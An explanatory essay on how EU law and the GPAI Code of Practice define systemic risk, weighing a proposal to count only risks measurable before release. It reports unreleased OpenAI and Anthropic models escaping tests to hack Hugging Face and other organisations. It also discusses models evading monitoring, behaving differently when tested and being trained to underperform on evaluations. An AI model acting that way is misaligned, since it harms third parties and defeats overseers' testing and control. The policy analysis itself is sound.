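# Defining systemic risk from general-purpose AI by what can be measured before release

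## What does EU law mean by a systemic risk from general-purpose AI?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of these duties depend on what an AI product is for, so a program that sorts job applications carries heavier duties than a spam filter. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which have so many uses that no single purpose describes them. Their providers are the companies or bodies that develop them and place them on the market. Providers of the most capable models have an extra duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

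People disagree about which risks from general-purpose AI count as systemic. In November 2024 two American policy researchers, Miles Brundage and Dean Ball, proposed counting only the risks that a developer can observe in a model before release. Critics reply that this leaves out harms that depend on how widely people use a model. Both sides must work from the same few provisions of the AI Act.

### Models and systems

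Article 3(63) of the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. It excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not yet reached the market. *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives the Commission's rougher working test, which is that the model can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the elementary steps of computer arithmetic).

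A model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a chat window. ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models, and so is a bank's customer-service assistant that runs on one of the same models. Recital 97 separates models from systems for legal certainty and lists the ways a model can reach the market, including direct download and an interface that other companies' software can use. In the bank's case, the duties on systemic risk fall on OpenAI, which may know very little about how the assistant is used.

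The Act's distinction between models and systems is not entirely clear, because it defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) identifies the same gap across governance frameworks generally, and argues that it causes practical problems when a regulator wants to give model providers and system providers different obligations.

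### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk in general as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but gives no formula for combining them. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore count as a risk, and so can a common but modest injury. The number of users matters even under this general definition. If a model's bad medical advice seriously harms one user in ten million each year, the same model will probably harm nobody in a year with 100,000 users, but about 50 people with 500 million.

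Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines those as capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as models improve. Something that only the best models could do in 2024 may be ordinary two years later, and a risk that came with it would arguably no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The definition's scope depends heavily on the word "specific", and lawyers disagree about how much it excludes.

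The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. This impact can come from the models' reach, or from negative effects that have already occurred or that one could reasonably foresee. The effects may be on people's health or safety, on public security, on fundamental rights, or on society more broadly. Reach means how many people and businesses use the models, directly or through other products. Foreseeable effects are enough, so a risk can qualify before any harm has occurred. The definition does not tie reach to a particular kind of harm, but Article 3(2) still applies, so the risk must be a risk of some harm.

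Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", though they need not actually do so. This chain runs from the provider through the firms that build on its model to the people who use their products, so hundreds of products may inherit a security flaw in one model.

For examples one has to turn to the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties of their own. Recital 110 begins with broad categories of harm:

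- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety
- negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security
- the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content

It then gives a more technical list of risks, which it credits to "international approaches". The list includes lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that escape human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes harmful bias, disinformation, damage to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

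The recital's list is expressly open-ended. Under the recital, systemic risk also increases with a model's capabilities and with its reach, so each side of the later dispute can cite part of that wording. The examples fit the definition a little awkwardly. Help with a nerve agent may well be specific to the most capable models, but an old and fairly weak model can produce discriminatory text.

### Which models, and which risks

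The question of which models the extra duties cover is easily confused with that of which risks the providers of those models must then assess.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Recital 111 says this count includes computation used for anything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It calls computation one of the relevant approximations for capability, but acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may be better understood after release.

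A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite the computation that went into it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission can also change the threshold, and may have to if it wants to keep the class small. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years.

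The Commission can also place a model in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the data and computation used in training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and its access to tools. They also include the number of end users and the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

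Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. As recital 114 describes them, providers must evaluate the model, particularly before its first release, and test it adversarially, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also protect it against cyberattack and keep assessing and mitigating systemic risks throughout its life, partly through post-market monitoring (collecting information on a model's effects after release). The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) and lists examples in recital 110, but it has no exhaustive list.

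If a company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it can determine from its training records that the model is over the threshold and the presumption applies. It then has to decide what to test for. Help with writing malware is an obvious candidate. But thousands of employers could also use products based on the model to screen job applicants, and the model could slightly mark down applicants with foreign names. The company can't determine from its training records whether this bias is a systemic risk. That depends on whether such bias is specific to high-impact capabilities, and perhaps on how many employers end up using the products, which nobody knows before release.

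If the company had used only 8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still have designated the model because of its many business users. The extra duties would then apply because of the model's reach, but the company would still not know whether it had to assess the harms that come with that reach.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's main attempt to fill this gap is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it (13, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. It names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks,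 loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies whether or not they sign it. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, since the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means, with less certainty that the Commission will accept them.

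The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole document, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model to which the safety chapter applies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. When the first list came out, the technology news site TechInformed reported that Meta had refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it set Europe "down the wrong path", and that no Chinese company was on the list. The large Chinese developers are still missing from the Commission's page. Most of the leading Western developers have therefore voluntarily committed to the Code's provisions on the four named risks, while Meta and the Chinese firms have only the Act's general wording to follow.

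### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and does so through the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models' providers. According to the European Commission's note on its enforcement powers, the AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The note describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

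Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, withholds documents, or refuses access to a model. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

When enforcement began, the Commission listed the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the list included the four risks from the Code and a fifth item, threats to fundamental rights. A press summary is not a legal interpretation and is limited evidence, but it suggests that the regulator does not regard the second question as closed.

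The first formal cases may come soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, though some outlets already call this an investigation. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

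The legal difficulty in these cases is mainly timing. Hacking by a model that has escaped its test environment comes under cyber offence and loss of control on almost any reading of the list of risks. But the Act does not cover models in research and development before they reach the market, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and some lawyers conclude that it cannot apply to a model under test. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

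### What a longer or shorter list changes

A company that has signed the safety chapter must take the same steps for each risk it identifies as systemic. It writes scenarios of how the harm could come about and runs evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter suggests allowing 20 business days or more for these evaluations in most cases, and as a rule the company must also bring in independent outside evaluators. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm and monitors the risk after release. It must also set in advance the level of risk it will accept, and it may release the model only if the risk stays within that level. The company reports all of this to the AI Office and must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

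The company must always put the four specified risks through this sequence, and must define measurable tiers of risk for them based on what the model can do. It must also compile a list of other possible risks from five broad types, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and put those it judges to be systemic through the same sequence. If tiers do not suit one of these other risks, the company may use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

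If the company with the biased screening model counts the bias as a systemic risk, it has to pay for the tests and the outside evaluators, and it may have to hold the model back until it can reduce the bias to an acceptable level. If it decides the bias is not a systemic risk, it can release the model without that work, but the chapter requires it to describe to the AI Office how it identified risks. Either way, it must report a serious incident, such as a breach of EU fundamental-rights law to which its model contributed, within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement.

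## What is the case for counting only risks that can be measured before release?

Brundage and Ball's November 2024 proposal would remove most of the uncertainty for the company with the biased hiring model, because the company could decide from tests of its own model which risks it had to count as systemic.

Brundage had headed policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, an American research institute. They wrote their proposal as a comment on the first draft of the Code of Practice, which had come out two weeks earlier. They supported the draft's transparency rules and did not oppose the Code as a whole. In places they wanted the transparency rules to go further, because they thought most of what a company tells its business customers about a model should also be public. They also asked for more specific protection of whistleblowers. The main cut they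 proposed was to the list of risks.

### Objections to the first draft

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could add others, and the draft listed a dozen possibilities, from major accidents to effects on economic stability, "human agency" and "society as a whole". The drafters had not settled how to choose which risks to include, and they asked readers for criteria.

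Brundage and Ball replied that "less is more", because they thought the list would spread the attention of companies and regulators too thinly over very different problems. They also pointed out that the draft gave no method for measuring any of the risks. This mattered little for cyber offence and CBRN weapons, because the major Western developers already tested for those risks under commitments they had made to the White House and at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. But it was much less clear how a company or a regulator could assess a model's negative effects on society as a whole.

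Their remaining objection was that some of the listed effects appear only after people have used a model for a while, so a developer would have to assume that every model still in development might have them. A model could then lose its systemic risk if its release went well, or acquire one later. This is slightly overstated when applied to the Act, because a harmless first year does not take a model out of the class with systemic risk. The objection works better against the list of risks that a provider must assess, and especially against one passage of the draft.

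In that passage, Oliver and colleagues wrote that there was "less need for more comprehensive measures" for a new model with the same high-impact capabilities as models that others had already released safely. Brundage and Ball asked why the first developer should bear duties that later ones escape, when the first developer's precautions may be the reason nothing went wrong. Suppose one company spends heavily on filters that block questions about nerve agents, and no attack follows. A competitor could cite the absence of attacks to justify releasing a similar model with weaker filters. Oliver and colleagues did require that appropriate mitigations had been sufficient for the earlier models, but they did not say that the later developer must adopt the same ones.

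### Four tests for a systemic risk

Brundage and Ball's remedy contains four separate tests:

- **Observability:** the risk rests on characteristics of the model that developers can reasonably observe before release.
- **Formal evaluation:** developers can measure the risk by objective criteria.
- **Marginal risk:** developers count only the risk that the model adds to what currently available models already make possible.
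- **Damage:** the risk is truly extreme, for example equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage.

They named five risks they believed developers could measure before release: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, autonomous AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. They did not apply the damage test to these five, because it was only for future additions to the list, and they did not work through the categories they left out. Applying all four tests to everything in the draft, including a type of content that the drafters raised as an open question, gives roughly the following results. A dash means that the category has already failed an earlier test.

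| Category in the first draft | Observability | Formal evaluation | Marginal risk | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plausible | Passes |
| CBRN | Yes, except much of nuclear | Yes, with the same exception | Yes | Plausible | Passes, with a generous reading for nuclear |
| Loss of control | Abilities yes, propensities partly | Partly | Partly | Plausible | Passes on a generous reading of observability |
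| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps in small steps | Only through later models | Passes on a generous reading of damage |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Effects on individuals yes, on a society no | Partly | Partly | Hard to price | Passes on a generous reading of observability |
| Large-scale discrimination | Bias yes, scale no | Yes, for bias | Doubtful | Hard to price | Fails observability if scale matters, otherwise probably marginal risk |
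| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images (open question) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely | Fails marginal risk or damage |
| Privacy infringements and surveillance | Leaks of personal data yes, surveillance no | Yes, for leaks | Doubtful | Doubtful | Surveillance fails observability, leaks probably fail marginal risk |
| Environmental resources | Energy per query yes, total use no | Yes, for energy per query | Doubtful | Unlikely for one model | Total use fails observability |
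| Major accidents | No | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Public health | Not beyond CBRN | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Safety | Not beyond the five risks | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Democratic processes | Not beyond persuasion | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Public and economic security | Not beyond cyber offence and CBRN | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Critical infrastructure | Not beyond cyber offence | – | – | – | Fails observability |
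| Fundamental rights | Not beyond bias and data leaks | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Economic stability | No | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Human agency | No | – | – | – | Fails observability |
| Society as a whole | No | – | – | – | Fails observability |

The observability test excludes far more risks than the other tests. Less is lost than it may seem, because several of the broad categories that fail overlap with the five risks that remain. For example, an attack on a power grid is already covered as cyber offence. But if hundreds of hospitals come to depend on one model and it stops working, the harm comes from their dependence, which a developer can't observe in the model. Hugging Face, which opposed narrowing the list, was concerned about broader harms like this.

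Within CBRN, nuclear weapons risk is difficult to measure before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Loss of control is difficult for another reason. A developer can test whether a model can evade monitoring, but it also needs to know whether the model tends to do so, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Automated AI research passes the first three tests fairly easily, but its damage is indirect, since a model that speeds up research does harm mainly through the models it helps to build.

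Of the draft's categories, persuasion needs the most generous reading of "measurable" to qualify. It includes election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". A developer can show a model's messages to a few thousand volunteers and measure how far their opinions move. It can't measure trust in the media this way, because that depends on what millions of people read over several years. Persuasion therefore counts as measurable only if an effect on volunteers is good enough evidence of an effect on a country.

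If it is, discrimination should pass the observability test too. The developer of the hiring model can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, measure the gap in scores, and infer what would happen if thousands of employers used the model. Brundage and Ball don't explain why they keep persuasion on the list but remove discrimination. The marginal-risk test may be the reason, since a new model is often no more biased than existing ones, but a developer would have to test for bias to find that out. Much of the list depends on how much a developer may infer from a laboratory result, which their four tests don't specify.

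### Reasons for a narrow list

A narrow list of abilities gives companies more legal certainty, because a provider can compare its test results with the list before deciding whether to release a model. At that point it can't know how many employers will use the model next year. The fines for breaking the rules are large, so a provider facing a vague duty may either test for everything or do only what it expects the regulator to notice.

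The second reason is that each added risk increases the burden on companies. Oliver and colleagues had themselves proposed that the Code's measures should be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. Brundage and Ball argued that their five risks would keep the burden reasonable, because all five already featured directly or indirectly in companies' voluntary commitments and a growing number of researchers were studying them. This is a good argument for a short list but a weaker one for choosing risks by whether they can be measured, since a risk that is hard to measure may be much larger than one that is easy to measure.

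Measuring a risk before release also gives the developer a chance to prevent the harm by delaying the model, adding safeguards or restricting who has access. After a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests by experts, the unreleased Astra model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, so it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It also planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers.

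Measuring a risk just before release can be too late. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems the same summer was also unreleased. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said its monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). For cyber offence and loss of control, a developer has to measure some abilities early in training.

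A regulator can check compliance with a duty that rests on a formal evaluation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets a measurable threshold for cyber offence. A model crosses the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The AI Office could run the same challenges and measure the model's success rate itself. Two competent experts who disagree about a model's effect on human agency have no comparable way to settle the disagreement.

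However, an objective criterion is useful only to the extent that it tracks the harm, and companies can game it. A developer under pressure might train a model to do badly on the eight-hour challenges while it stays just as capable at hacking elsewhere. Oliver and colleagues wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, and advised against using proxies unnecessarily.

### Abilities and probabilities

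That connection is weakest for probability, because an evaluation mostly measures what a model can do. Suppose tests show that novices who use a model complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 20% of attempts. If five people a year try, the expected number of successes is one. If 50 people try, it is ten, so the risk is ten times as large even though the model and its test score are the same.

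The first draft divided the inputs to such a calculation into dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and factors around the model, including the number of users, access to tools, the number and willingness of bad actors, and how vulnerable society is. Before release, a developer can observe capabilities and, less reliably, propensities. It controls a few of the surrounding factors, such as access to tools, but can only forecast most of the others.

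A defender of the proposal could reply that nobody needs an exact probability before taking precautions. For each danger, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who might cause severe harm and how, and then sets a level of ability at which the risk would rise meaningfully. That is sensible, but experts must then judge how much risk a given ability creates. The ability itself is also uncertain, because people may later find better ways to draw it out of the model, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

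Companies therefore often act because they can't rule a danger out. METR notes that in 2025 Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because each model *may* have reached a threshold for biological risk. This was reasonable given what was at stake, but none of the three companies had measured the probability of an attack.

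If expert judgement is acceptable for biological weapons, it is hard to exclude hiring bias merely because its eventual scale is a forecast. Irreversibility, which is not among Brundage and Ball's four tests, is a better reason than measurability to give biological weapons priority. A regulator can find a biased hiring model after release and order changes, although too late for some applicants, but it can't undo an epidemic.

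### A baseline that rises with each model

The marginal-risk test has a sound basis. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to exploit a certain flaw, delaying a second model with the same ability deprives its users of its benefits in the meantime and protects almost nobody. Brundage and Ball therefore wanted developers to compare each new model with those currently available, although this baseline changes whenever somebody releases a model.

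Suppose again that evaluators measure how often novices complete a dangerous procedure, and that they succeed 5% of the time without AI. The regulator counts a model as a systemic risk if it raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the best available model. Five companies then release models in turn:

| Model | Success rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
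|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
| B | 21% | 8 points | 16 points |
| C | 29% | 8 points | 24 points |
| D | 37% | 8 points | 32 points |
| E | 45% | 8 points | 40 points |

None of the five models counts as a systemic risk, yet novices now succeed nine times as often as they did without AI. If 100 people a year made the attempt, the expected number of successes would have risen from five to 45. If the regulator had compared every model with the original 5% success rate, model B and all later ones would have counted.

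Brundage and Ball noted that the path to fully autonomous AI research may be gradual, and concluded that the Code should emphasise what each new model adds. But a moving baseline works worst when progress is gradual, because each addition is small.

The moving baseline also brings back the unfairness they had complained about. If one company's model raises the success rate from 5% to 45%, that company must assess and reduce the risk. A competitor that releases an equally capable model a month later adds nothing to the rate, so it doesn't have to. One fix would be to compare models as the public can use them. If the first model reliably refuses dangerous requests, the public's success rate stays near 5%, and a competitor without such safeguards adds 40 points. But the competitor would then have to know how well the first company's safeguards hold up, which outsiders often can't tell. Brundage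 and Ball accepted that someone would still have to specify what counts as an available model and when two models are similar enough.

OpenAI instead uses a fixed baseline. Its main biological threshold concerns how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This prevents the slow drift in the example above. But after some years, even a fairly weak model may exceed the baseline, although withholding it would make little difference.

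OpenAI deals with this drawback in a separate clause on marginal risk. If a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Keeping the risk on OpenAI's list and changing only the safeguards is better than removing the risk, though several reductions that each seem too small to matter could together increase the risk meaningfully.

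### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

Among the company documents considered here, the closest counterpart to Brundage and Ball's tests is in the same framework, whose second version appeared in April 2025, five months after their comment. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way in which the capability could cause severe harm.
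- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** people can't already cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

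"Measurable" combines Brundage and Ball's tests of observability and formal evaluation, while "net new" means marginal risk relative to a fixed date. OpenAI's threshold for severity is much higher than Brundage and Ball's $10 billion. OpenAI's last criterion has no equivalent in their proposal, and it gives the clearest reason to leave out harms such as hiring bias, which people can often correct later.

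OpenAI's criteria were similar to Brundage and Ball's tests but produced a shorter list, with only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities in a second group for further research. It also put most of what Brundage and Ball called loss of control there, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive, because it considered its accounts of how the harm would occur too immature.

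Persuasion, which the previous version had tracked, was in neither group. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle these risks through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

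OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. Its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm and does not mention measurement, so the decision is not direct evidence that developers can't measure persuasion before release.

More direct evidence came in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to show how it complies with EU and Californian law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts manipulation back on the list because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks. Its threshold for harm is also much lower, and a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses is enough to meet it. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no tiers of ability for it, although it gives three for each of the other risks. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with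 manipulation better than tests before release.

OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, since fewer tests before release mean fewer possible delays. But METR, which sells no such models, also left the tier for manipulation blank in its template, with a note that the developer should define a measurable one. This doesn't prove that defining one is impossible. Still, persuasion is the weakest of Brundage and Ball's five examples by their own standard, and the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for it.

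OpenAI's criteria may soon change. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new procedures, with written safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. But as of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the framework's April 2025 version.

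OpenAI applied that version's cyber threshold to Astra on 1 September. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it would halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached the threshold while OpenAI was still working on the update.

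## How did the EU's Code of Practice arrive at four named risks?

While OpenAI had to choose risks only for its own models, the Code of Practice's drafters had to choose them for every company that would sign it, and they did so in public over eight months. Brundage and Ball's comment was one of many. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

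The first draft, from November 2024, named six risks that every signatory would have to assess. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) cut the list to five, and the third draft, from March 2025, cut it to four. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), kept the same four. The duty to look for other risks became stricter over the same period.

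| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks | Removed or moved since the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add others, such as major accidents, surveillance, and effects on public health, economic stability or human agency | – |
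| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories consider accidents, malfunctions, reliance on a few models, privacy, surveillance, child abuse material and any other large-scale effect | Automated AI research moves into loss of human oversight |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Signatories must add a risk if they can reasonably foresee it and it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Examples include accidents, discrimination, privacy and financial stability | Discrimination moves to the examples. Reliance on a few models, surveillance and human agency disappear |
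| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Signatories must compile candidates from five broad types and decide which are systemic. Examples now include public mental health and concentration of power | Economic security replaces financial stability |

The first draft made looking beyond the list optional. The second draft was inconsistent, because one passage committed signatories to considering the additional risks and another invited them to. The third draft required a company to add any further risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the final text, a company has to follow a procedure for finding further risks even if it isn't already aware of any.

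Later versions dropped some examples. The second draft mentioned failures that can follow when a whole system relies on a few models, like the hospitals that all depend on one model. Neither later text names this risk, although a company could still identify it under "critical sectors or infrastructure".

The AI Office was unsure whether the list belonged in the Code. In a note in the second draft, it pointed out that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, and that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines. The list nevertheless stayed in the Code.

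### What happened to discrimination

The first draft covered large-scale discrimination in a single line. In the second, the drafters tied it to a model's propensities and gave two examples: automated decisions that affect large numbers of people, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. They left out deliberate misuse and lawful expression. The biased hiring model fits this description almost exactly. Its developer would have had to define risk tiers for the bias, including an unacceptable tier, and could have based them partly on how widely it expected employers to use the model.

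The third draft made discrimination one of several examples of risks to fundamental rights that a company might select. The drafters said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with some of the rest. Civil-society groups objected, including the digital rights organisation CDT in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

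Discrimination does not seem to have been dropped from the list because it was hard to measure. The European Commission's second draft listed the considerations the drafters had used to choose the risks. One was that a risk should be "assessable at the level of model providers", meaning that methods to assess it existed or could reasonably be developed. The list they drew up on this basis included discrimination, so in December 2024 they evidently thought developers could assess it.

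Three months later, the drafters removed both discrimination and the consideration of whether a risk could be measured. They wrote that practical considerations of this kind might change and might depend on each company's circumstances. This suggests they did not remove discrimination because bias was too hard to measure, since that would have been a good reason to keep the consideration.

The final text still mentions discrimination in several places, but none of these passages requires a company to treat bias as a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues listed non-discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks, and discriminatory bias among the propensities that can give rise to such risks. They also expanded the March draft's sources of risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

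### What happened to automated AI research

Automated AI research stayed on the compulsory list, but as part of another risk. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had listed it as a separate risk, because models that do AI research could greatly speed up development and lead to unpredictable new models. In December the drafters moved it into "loss of human oversight", which they renamed "loss of control" in March.

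The March draft no longer mentioned the pace of development, referring instead to autonomous research that could produce new models unpredictably and without adequate safeguards. The final text lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible sources of loss of control.

This matters for a company whose model doubles the speed of its research while engineers still approve every experiment. Under the first draft, the company would have had to treat automated research as a systemic risk. Under the final text, it has to ask whether such research could cause people to lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It might reasonably answer no, even if its own safety testers were struggling to keep up with the new models.

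The AI Office still receives some of the relevant information. In the report that accompanies each model, a company must describe how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models. It must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

### The four definitions

Appendix 1.4 of the final text defines the four specified risks. CBRN risk means that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making such weapons or materials significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use, and significantly increasing the harm they could do. Because the definition covers accidents, it could apply to a well-meaning researcher who follows a model's bad advice and releases a pathogen.

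Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, helping to run an operation or repeating an attack against many targets. As with CBRN, the definition includes significantly lowering barriers for attackers, but it doesn't specify what to compare the model with. A company could compare it with a search engine or with the best model already on the market, and might reach opposite conclusions depending on which it chose.

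Loss of control is the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can happen without a malicious user. The definition lists several possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and misalignment, which means that a model's aims differ from what people intend or value.

Harmful manipulation changed most between the drafts. By March, the drafters had narrowed the first draft's broad category to distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions they otherwise would not have made, causing significant harm on a large scale. The final definition is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

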